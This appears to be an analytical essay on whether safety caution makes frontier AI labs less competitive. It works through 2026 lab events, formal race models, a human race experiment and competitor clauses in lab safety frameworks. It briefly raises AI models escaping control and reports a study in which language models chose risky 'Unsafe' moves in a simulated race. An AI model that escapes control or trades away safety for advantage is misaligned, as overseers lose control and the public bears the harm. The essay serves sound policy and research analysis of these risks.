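xAI is still the most useful comparison, because it fell behind without much caution and without a shortage of chips. Its data centre in Memphis, Colossus, reportedly used less than half of its computing capacity in 2025. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. In August Musk temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to the New York Times, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). In November the head of SpaceX's AI division told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic.

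Musk was equally frank in public, writing on 10 November that his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched in September and had already surpassed with Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, though he gave no benchmark results. His engineers had been replacing much of the software behind Grok's training with their own code. A technical bet like this can delay a lab by months or spare it years of work, however careful the lab is.

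xAI's position looks better on some measures. Grok 4.6 scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks in August, level with Claude Opus 5, according to a post on X relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). That was the same month in which Musk told his engineers that they couldn't compete. So xAI trailed by its owner's own account, but perhaps not by much on every kind of work.

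xAI's case shows that a lab can have plenty of chips and few scruples and still fall behind. It doesn't show that caution is harmless, because xAI might have fallen further behind if it had been more careful. It also shows that a more careful lab can absorb a failing lab's resources, as Anthropic took over chips that xAI could not use well. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

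### Anthropic's success and its costs

People who want to believe that safety pays can likewise read too much into Anthropic's success. The company is clearly competitive. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that it took nearly two-thirds of customers' AI spending on Vercel, a platform for software developers. But its technical lead is thin. Thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 tops the Artificial Analysis index only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it ties with OpenAI's and Google's best models at about 62.

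Anthropic may have succeeded partly by giving up some of its caution. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. If they did, the company leading in 2026 is not following the plan those supporters backed, and its success is weak evidence about whether that plan could have worked.

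Anthropic may also have succeeded despite its caution. Several of its founders had led the work on GPT-3, and that experience, which few new labs could match, might have made up for a considerable handicap from its safety rules. Without those rules, it might have been further ahead.

One of those rules delayed Anthropic's pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month while the company improved its defences against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports this from the company's prospectus. A month's delay amounts to a little over one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or less if the chips were used for other work in the meantime. Theft would have given the model to competitors, so the precaution also protected Anthropic's lead.

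A month's delay still matters commercially. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a lab that launches late misses a good part of its model's best sales period.

Other costs depend on how governments react. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and warns that the dispute could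 lead customers to delay purchases or avoid the company.

The refusal also brought in customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store chart in the following days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. App downloads are worth much less than large contracts, so they probably did not fully make up for the penalty. But one administration chose to impose that penalty, and a different government might have rewarded the same refusal.

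### What the International AI Safety Report found

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, supports a modest version of the claim that caution holds developers back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first. For example, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but the report finds only limited evidence on whether these work in the long term.

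The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), drew on economic theory and studies of other industries. Firms tend to spend too little on safety where competition is fierce, fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little, and a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. AI fits much of this description, but the report acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety spending by AI companies. It added that a risky release can damage a company's reputation, so the incentive to be careful may be stronger over a longer period than it looks.

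Both editions describe incentives, so neither implies that a careful lab must fail. A handicap of a month or two would be enough to tempt every company to cut corners, but a good lab could still overcome it.

### OpenAI's board crisis

People draw lessons before they have good evidence, as OpenAI's board crisis showed. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within a week. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk.

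Some investors blamed effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, wrote at the time that the directors' devotion to the movement could have delayed the benefits of AI. On this reading, people who worry about catastrophe can't be trusted to run an important company.

The evidence for that reading is poor. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair, concluded in March 2024 that neither product safety nor the pace of development was the reason for the decision. OpenAI was not struggling technically either, since GPT-4 was then the best model available. The crisis therefore helps show who holds power in an AI company, but it provides almost no evidence on whether caution makes a lab less competitive.

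Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, instead said that the crisis showed how fragile this kind of voluntary governance was, and that the world should not rely on it. His view is a reason to favor binding rules, which would hold even when a company's staff and investors would rather go faster. Both supporters and opponents of more safety oversight could therefore cite the crisis in their favor.

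### How people would read a stall

A real stall would probably produce the same division. Musk's comments on Anthropic suggest how quickly opinions of a lab can change with its results. In September 2025 he wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes" for the company. By July 2026, after it had released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, he was calling it the leader in AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). He didn't mention its safety rules in either comment. Ten months of bad models could presumably reverse his opinion again.

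If Anthropic stalled, investors would be ready to blame its caution. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a measurement of the effect. Zvi thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Still, shareholders who lost money would remember the warning, and executives might encourage them to blame caution, since being too careful is less embarrassing than building a poor model.

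Rival labs would interview the stalled lab's staff, hire some of them, and soon hear whether safety reviews or failed experiments had held it back. But they would also have a motive to prefer whichever account justified their own speed. Officials would have less inside knowledge and might rely on what the surviving companies told them.

Some commentators have already concluded, without pointing to any lab's failure, that caution cannot compete. Atlas Daily took Anthropic's rewritten safety policy as a sign that competitive pressure will always defeat caution. One company's policy change is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the reaction suggests that critics would need little evidence to draw the same conclusion from a stalled lab.

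A careful lab's failure could instead be read as strengthening the case for regulation. If caution puts a lab at a disadvantage because competitors can skip it, a rule that binds all of them would remove most of the disadvantage. This argument works only if caution caused the failure. People who want regulation therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much caution holds a lab back, and may end up agreeing on that point with people who oppose regulation.

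### Evidence that could settle it

The best evidence about why the lab fell behind would come from its own schedule records. If it was a year behind and its documented safety delays added up to two months, caution would explain about a sixth of the gap, plus any losses the records don't show, such as experiments nobody proposed. A lag that began before the lab adopted its strictest rules would point to another cause. It would also help to know whether departing customers complained about refusals and late releases or about weak models.

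If the lab later dropped its rules and quickly caught up, that would be some evidence that the rules had held it back, but weaker evidence than it might seem, because a lab in crisis usually changes its managers, funding and research plans at the same time. A similar recovery at a lab that had no such rules to drop, such as Meta's with Muse Spark, would suggest that those other changes can be enough for a lab to catch up.

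Other evidence would show which lesson people had learned. If investors blamed caution, the valuations of other safety-focused labs should fall further than those of ordinary labs of similar age and size. If all of them fell by similar amounts, investors had probably lost confidence in AI start-ups generally. For rivals, the evidence would be whether they shortened their testing in the following months, and for officials, whether new bills made safety testing compulsory or relaxed the requirements for it.

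## What race models predict when the most cautious lab drops out

If a careful lab stalled, its rivals' behavior would depend on their incentives as well as on the lesson they drew from the stall. Economists and others study these incentives with race models, in which developers can give up some safety for a better chance of finishing first. Most of these models imply that a race with fewer developers is safer. But most also assume that all developers are equally careful, so this result doesn't show whether the race becomes safer when the most careful one leaves.

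### Lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the basic model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

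A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that if the winner has safety *s*, its expected payoff is *s* and every loser's is (1 − *e*)*s*.

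Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that lab A leads lab B by *d*. If A chooses safety *s*, B has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking therefore gives B a payoff of almost *s* − *d*, while letting A win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. B holds back if

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader, A, wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (*d*/*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

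For example, if labs A, B and C have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5, then A leads by 0.1 and its safety is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The table shows what happens if one lab leaves.

| | Leader's lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A leaves | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| B leaves | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| C leaves | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

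C's exit changes nothing because C never threatened the leader. (Real laggards may matter more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a behavioural experiment, links falling behind to riskier choices.) A's exit lowers the risk only because B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B was. If C's capability were 0.85, B would lead by 0.05 after A left, and the chance of disaster would rise from 80% to 90%.

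Anthropic was the leader in late 2026, so A's exit is the relevant case. On the November index, Anthropic was three points ahead of OpenAI, which was two points ahead of Google. If index points are proportional to the model's units of capability, OpenAI's safety as the new leader would be about two-thirds of Anthropic's. The gaps are too small and uncertain to treat this as a forecast, but it does show that losing the leader can make a race closer.

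Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over many possible races by drawing each lab's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. With *µ* = 1 and enmity 0.5, their formula gives an average risk of 53% for three labs and 42% for two. The entire reduction comes from races in which the runner-up drops out. The gaps between neighbouring labs have the same average size throughout the ranking, so the average risk stays at 53% if the leader or the last lab leaves, and drops to 19% if the runner-up does.

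What the teams know also matters. The next table uses the same *µ* and enmity.

| What each team knows | Risk with three teams | Risk with two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 33.3% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 53.1% | 41.7% |

Two teams are safer than three in every row, but Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *µ* = 3, the risk is 7.4% for three teams and 8.3% for two. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

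### A leader that won't cut corners

The teams in this model have the same values and differ only in capability, so A's safety of 0.2 reflects its narrow lead, not its principles.

Now suppose that A has a rule never to let its safety fall below 0.9. If A still won, the chance of disaster would be 10%. If A dropped out, B would win with a safety of 0.6 and the chance would rise to 40%, as defenders of careful labs would expect.

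But A would not win. Its score would be at most 0.1, and B could beat that with any safety below 0.8. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.8 to B, while letting A win would be worth half of 0.9, or 0.45. B must also stay ahead of C, which limits its safety to 0.6. The chance of disaster is therefore 40% whether A leaves or stays. A's rule has halved the original risk of 80%, but only because A no longer wins. If a leader takes more care than its lead allows, a rival will overtake it, so a lab whose rule requires that much care has in effect already dropped out.

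In this model, a careful lab's exit raises risk only if something lets the lab win despite its caution. This could happen if its rivals mind it winning less than they mind each other winning. If B and C had an enmity of only 0.1 towards A, A could choose a safety of 0.1/0.1 = 1. The risk of disaster would then be zero while A was in the race and 40% if it left. Such goodwill seems unlikely between Anthropic and OpenAI, given how hard they compete for business customers.

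Agreements could reduce enmity somewhat. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which the winner gives part of any enormous profit to good causes. If every lab pledged half, and regarded a rival's donated profits as 20% as bad as a disaster, enmity would in effect fall from 0.5 to 0.28, and A's safety in the original example would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. The clause doesn't require a careful lab, but someone would have to persuade the others to sign.

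### When luck can decide the race

A careful lab might also win by luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let the competitor with the lower score win some of the time. They wrote about two states rather than companies, but the mathematics is the same. If A and B have scores *k*<sub>A</sub> and *k*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that A wins is

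e^(*m* *k*<sub>A</sub>) / (e^(*m* *k*<sub>A</sub>) + e^(*m* *k*<sub>B</sub>)).

Here *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0, each lab is equally likely to win. As *m* grows, the lab with the higher score wins more reliably, and in the limit the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity.

Suppose the careful lab A again has a safety of 0.9 and a score of 0.1, while B has a safety of 0.6 and a score of 0.3. If we ignore C, A has a 27% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5. The overall risk of disaster is then 0.27 × 10% + 0.73 × 40%, or about 32%. If A leaves and B doesn't change its behaviour, the risk rises to 40%. But B may take more care once it has less competition, and if its safety rises above 0.68, A's exit makes the world safer. At a decisiveness of 20, A would win only about 2% of the time, so its exit would hardly matter.

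This version is closer to the dispute over stalls because a careful lab has some chance of winning and its rivals can respond to its exit. It also shows that a lab's caution does little to reduce global risk unless the lab has a real chance of being first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that, at maximum enmity, a race is more dangerous if everyone knows everyone's capability than if each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that this holds only in highly decisive races, where a tiny advantage settles the outcome. Competitors who learn one another's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut corners. Cutting corners has the larger effect in highly decisive races, and relaxing has the larger effect when luck matters more. In one example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information becomes riskier than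 private information at a decisiveness of about 6.

News of a stall could therefore make the remaining labs more careful or less careful. If the runner-up stalls, the leader learns that it has more room for safety. If the leader stalls and its two pursuers discover that they are level, they may cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness should be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and frontier labs in 2026 were mostly refining known methods. That makes corner-cutting more plausible than it would be in an early, exploratory field.

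A wide gap may not be safe either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, a larger gap between rivals lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

The results so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a lab can do harm while testing a model that never leads the field, as the breaches of 2026 showed. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's safety too, competitors took less care, because each got less of the benefit of its own precautions. Safety falls by a quarter if both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.5 and nobody knows anyone's capability. A stalled lab that stopped running dangerous models would reduce this problem, because more of the remaining risk would depend on the winner's own choices.

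### How much rivals slow down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models speed directly. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize, but research also increases the hazard of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake. With three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.

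A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if slowing down cuts cumulative hazard by enough. The required cut is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the value of a month's head start in the contest, and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake. In Gan's main example the requirement is 8.3% a month for three labs and 5.0% for two. If all the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would be 0.25%, because no lab would gain by getting ahead of the others.

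| | Racing labs' computing power spent on research | Time to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three nearly stops | 35% at each rival | About 20 months | 57% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the model's other values to reproduce it. The informative results are the changes from 75%, though these also depend on the model's assumptions.

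For the two-lab result, Gan assumes that two labs working at a given speed create as much total hazard as three, so a lab's departure doesn't reduce the hazard by itself. Risk falls to 53% only because the remaining labs slow down. They do so because each has one fewer rival for the prize and its own research now accounts for half of the total hazard instead of a third. If the departure also removed that lab's third of the hazard, the remaining labs would have less reason to slow down. By Gan's formula, the required cut would then be 7.5% a month, the remaining labs would use close to 35% of their computing power for research, and the risk would be about 56%.

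When one lab nearly stops, most of the reduction in risk comes from its own inactivity. If its rivals had continued at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%, so the lab's inactivity accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points and its rivals' response for the other four. That response depends on the prize being large. In the main example, rivals don't react at all to a small amount of restraint, and they would speed up if the prize were a smaller part of what is at stake.

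The labs in Gan's model are also equally careful. If one lab instead created a tenth as much hazard as each of the others at the same speed, the risk with all three racing at 50% would be 62%. If that lab nearly stopped and its rivals slowed to 35%, the risk would fall to 56%, a drop of six points, compared with 18 when the labs are equally careful. An increase of about a fifth in the rivals' hazard would cancel that drop.

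Such a rise could happen if the rivals had relied on the careful lab's safety research. When Gan makes safety research a quarter less productive at all three labs in the model, the risk rises from 75% to 89%. It would have risen to 86% even if the labs had kept to their original speed, because they learn less about safety. But they also learn less from each month of delay, so they speed up, putting as much computing power into research as the model allows. One lab's stall is unlikely to damage the whole field's safety research this much, but the example suggests that losing such research can speed up a race as well as make it more dangerous.

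Making safety research more productive also leads labs to race faster. In Gan's calculations, the extra speed cancels 26–34% of the gain in safety.

Gan's results are weaker evidence for people who think catastrophe is less likely. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. Below about 12%, no value of the head start makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research, so the model can't reproduce the race it is meant to explain. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those figures don't assume a full-speed race, so the relevant risk should be higher, but it may still be below 12%.

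### Stops that rivals can see

Rivals can respond to a stall only if they know about it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. A disaster ends all profits, so even a purely selfish firm has a reason to stop.

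A firm keeps advancing as long as the proportional gain in profit from doing so exceeds the hazard. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this gain is 0.3 plus the rival's market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially with the level of technology. While the firms are tied, each has half the market, so the gain is 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 at technology level 3.5. If either firm stops there and the other sees it, the other has too little left to gain and stops too, so each can stop without fear that its rival will carry on.

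If a firm stalls before that point, the survivor continues at first but stops earlier than it would have without the stall, because it takes market share from the stalled firm and has less and less left to win. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's rule to stalls at different levels.

| Level at which one firm stalls | Level at which the survivor stops | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 44% |
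| 1 | 2.3 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 64% |
| No stall: both stop together | 3.5 | 78% |

An early, visible stall is good news in this example. But the benefit would be smaller with OpenAI and Google both still in the race, because they would still be competing with each other. A rival that sees a stall also can't be sure it is permanent, since Meta returned to within about six months of the frontier.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm learns the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delays are long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would lose ground while its unaware rival continued, and it would still face the risk its rival creates, so it prefers to continue. If firms detect a stop quickly enough, both eventually stop, but the technology can go past the safer stopping point by an amount that depends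 on the delay.

Trust has a similar effect when each firm suspects its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If risk is high enough that sensible firms would prefer to stop together immediately, low trust still leads them to race until disaster. At intermediate trust they may either stop immediately or race until disaster, and at high trust the second outcome becomes very unlikely. Faster detection can do harm at intermediate trust because it lets each firm wait for the other to stop first.

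### Why a hidden stall is worse

A secretive lab that stalls may benefit the world less than one that stalls in public. Its models become less dangerous either way, but rivals that don't know about the stall have no reason to relax and may keep racing.

The United States has overestimated its rivals in past arms races. It pursued the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would get there first. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. They also describe how the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1961, the Americans learned that the Soviets had only four, when the United States had 40.

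Safe Superintelligence is the most obvious candidate for a hidden stall. If it had stalled, it would have commercial reasons to keep that secret, even though everyone else has an interest in knowing. The secrecy would probably do modest harm, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly race against one another. Those three would find it harder to hide a stall for long, since customers and benchmarking firms test their models every few months.

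Secrecy also matters if labs can slow down and speed up again, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In this model, safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced firm is ahead of safety. The firms race if the hazard is low and pace themselves if it is high, and either outcome is possible at intermediate levels. When they pace themselves, the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety, and the follower catches up. Pacing is harder to sustain when rivals must wait longer to see a firm's internal models, because the firm can build up a larger secret lead.

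Two level firms that care only about profit both prefer pacing to racing only if the effective hazard of racing is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which their profits grow when both advance at top speed. If safety improves at 60% of top speed and profits grow at 30% a year, the hazard must be at least 0.4 × 0.3, or 12% a year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is equivalent to little more than 1% a year, so at that hazard these firms would race. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace at a lower hazard.

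In this model, if a careful lab stalls while it is in the lead, safety work has a short time to catch up. Suppose the lab is two months ahead and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The frontier stands still for the two months its rival needs to catch up, and safety advances as far as it would need to match one month of full-speed progress. With leads as narrow as those of late 2026, that would be most of the benefit, unless the rival then chose to slow down.

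### When rivals inherit the resources

A stalled lab's chips, staff and money may pass to its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, the industry puts more of it into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms can therefore make the race safer in some conditions. By the same logic, the exit of a typical lab can also make it safer if the lab's resources go to the survivors.

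When an unusually careful lab drops out, the industry may put more into speed even if each remaining lab becomes more careful. Suppose that three labs have equal resources. The careful one puts 30% of its resources into speed and the other two put in 60% each, for an average of 50%. If the careful lab fails and the survivors take over its resources, they may feel less pressure to race and cut their share to 55%. The industry would then put 55% of its resources into speed, up from 50%. The total falls only if the survivors cut their share below 50%.

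Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that the entry of a cautious public developer improves welfare under some conditions. A private lab differs in that it has investors to repay, but the finding suggests that the kind of lab that leaves can matter as much as the number that remain.

The table sets out what each model implies about a lab's exit and the assumption most responsible for the result.

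| Model | Prediction | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | The runner-up's exit lowers risk or leaves it unchanged, the leader's can raise or lower it, and a distant laggard's changes nothing | The highest score always wins, and all labs are equally careful by nature |
| The same model with a safety floor of 0.9 for the leader | Its exit changes nothing in the example, but would raise risk from 10% to 40% if it could win | A rival overtakes any leader that takes more care than its lead allows |
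| Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a careful lab added | Its exit raises risk unless the survivor becomes careful enough to compensate | Luck gives the careful lab a real chance of winning |
| Gan | Risk falls from 75% to 57% if one of three labs nearly stops, and to 53% with only two labs | The labs are equally careful, the prize is large, and 75% is the starting point |
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stops | A visible stall makes the survivor stop sooner, but if stops are hard to see, both firms may race to disaster | There are only two firms, and a disaster would end their profits |
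| Fudenberg and Koh, adjustable speed | A leader's stall gains time until its rival catches up | Only the most advanced firm creates risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A typical lab's exit shifts resources from speed to safety | The survivors inherit its resources and are no less careful than it was |

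## Pressure on a lagging lab to loosen its commitments

A lab that has fallen behind still trains models and may relax its safety rules to catch up, unlike a lab that drops out, which most race models treat as adding no further risk. Relaxing those rules would shrink *a*, the reduction in the lab's own hazard. Suppose a careful lab at the frontier contributes a hazard of 0.2% a year, and the weaker models it has after a stall would halve that. If it then drops enough precautions to triple its hazard, it contributes 0.3% a year, more than before the stall.

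### What a lagging lab has to gain

Suppose skipping some safety tests brings a launch forward by two months. A lab three months ahead of its rivals gains little, because it was going to be first anyway. A lab one month behind moves from second place to first, which matters a lot if most customers buy the best model. A lab a year behind gains almost nothing. The temptation to take a modest shortcut should therefore be strongest for a lab just behind the leader.

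A badly stalled lab may be tempted to take bigger risks because it has less to lose. A shortcut with a 5% chance of an accident that destroys the company would cost the owners of a $1 trillion lab $50 billion on average, but the owners of a $10 billion lab only $500 million. The harm to everyone else could be the same. Waiting is also riskier for the lagging lab, since its investors may refuse to fund another round and its best researchers have offers from the labs ahead.

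A lagging lab also has some incentives to keep its commitments. Safety frameworks usually tie safeguards to capability, so a lab with weaker models needs the expensive safeguards later, and by then it may be able to copy methods the leaders have developed. A reputation for care may also be one of the few advantages it has left.

### An experiment with human players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested some of these incentives in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance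 of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

The winner, but not the loser, could still lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

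Neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions held up. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who took more risks in a separate gambling task did not choose Unsafe more often. Behaviour did differ in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later. The signs of the reported statistics and the researchers' discussion indicate that players took fewer risks at the higher levels, although one caption states the opposite.

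Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 players made from the second round onward. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen it (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. The odds fell by about a quarter with each extra step a player was ahead (−0.296, *p* = 0.048).

The result about position is fragile. It loses statistical significance if the model leaves out each player's first-round choice (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). It also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the same model gives −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, both position and the rival's last choice narrowly miss significance at the 5% level.

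Even the firmer result about rivals is only suggestive. Researchers who look for patterns after their predictions fail are more likely to find some by chance. Each choice also depended on everything earlier in the race, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a rival's last move. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. And the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

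### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. They also re-ran the analysis of the human data and got almost identical coefficients. This confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, because Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper.

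Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the rules of the game caused this reversal, because a player who keeps choosing Unsafe tends to end up in the lead. The same problem makes the effect of position hard to interpret in the human data.

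It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. When the researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those that required it to update the state of the race. The study is therefore poor evidence about how labs would behave, and Claude's relative caution in it is not evidence of how cautious Anthropic would be.

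### Competitor clauses

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that let them respond to a rival's risk-taking by relaxing their own safeguards. Such a provision is called a competitor clause. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks. At least six appeared to measure their own risks against competitors' models, though Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were vague about it.

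OpenAI added the most detailed clause in April 2025. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with a dangerous level of capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

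Google DeepMind left itself more room to loosen its commitments. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September, but kept the argument that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry applies them. It may also lower the security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

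The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a lab achieves little by guarding its own. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely see what safeguards a rival has, and that the terrorist may not know about the rival's model. The argument is even weaker for accidents, which become more common as more people use poorly guarded models. It is also weaker for loss of control, because if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

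Small increases in risk also compound. If five companies in turn each raise total risk by 5%, which might seem acceptable each time, the total rises by 28%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its standards in one step, but the next company can then cite OpenAI's lower standards to justify lowering its own.

A lagging lab can use these clauses more easily than a leading one. A lab that reaches a dangerous capability six months after the first lab can probably point to an equally capable rival, which the first lab could not do. A lab with a narrow lead might still have been able to use Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 version, which also applied when a rival was about to reach the threshold.

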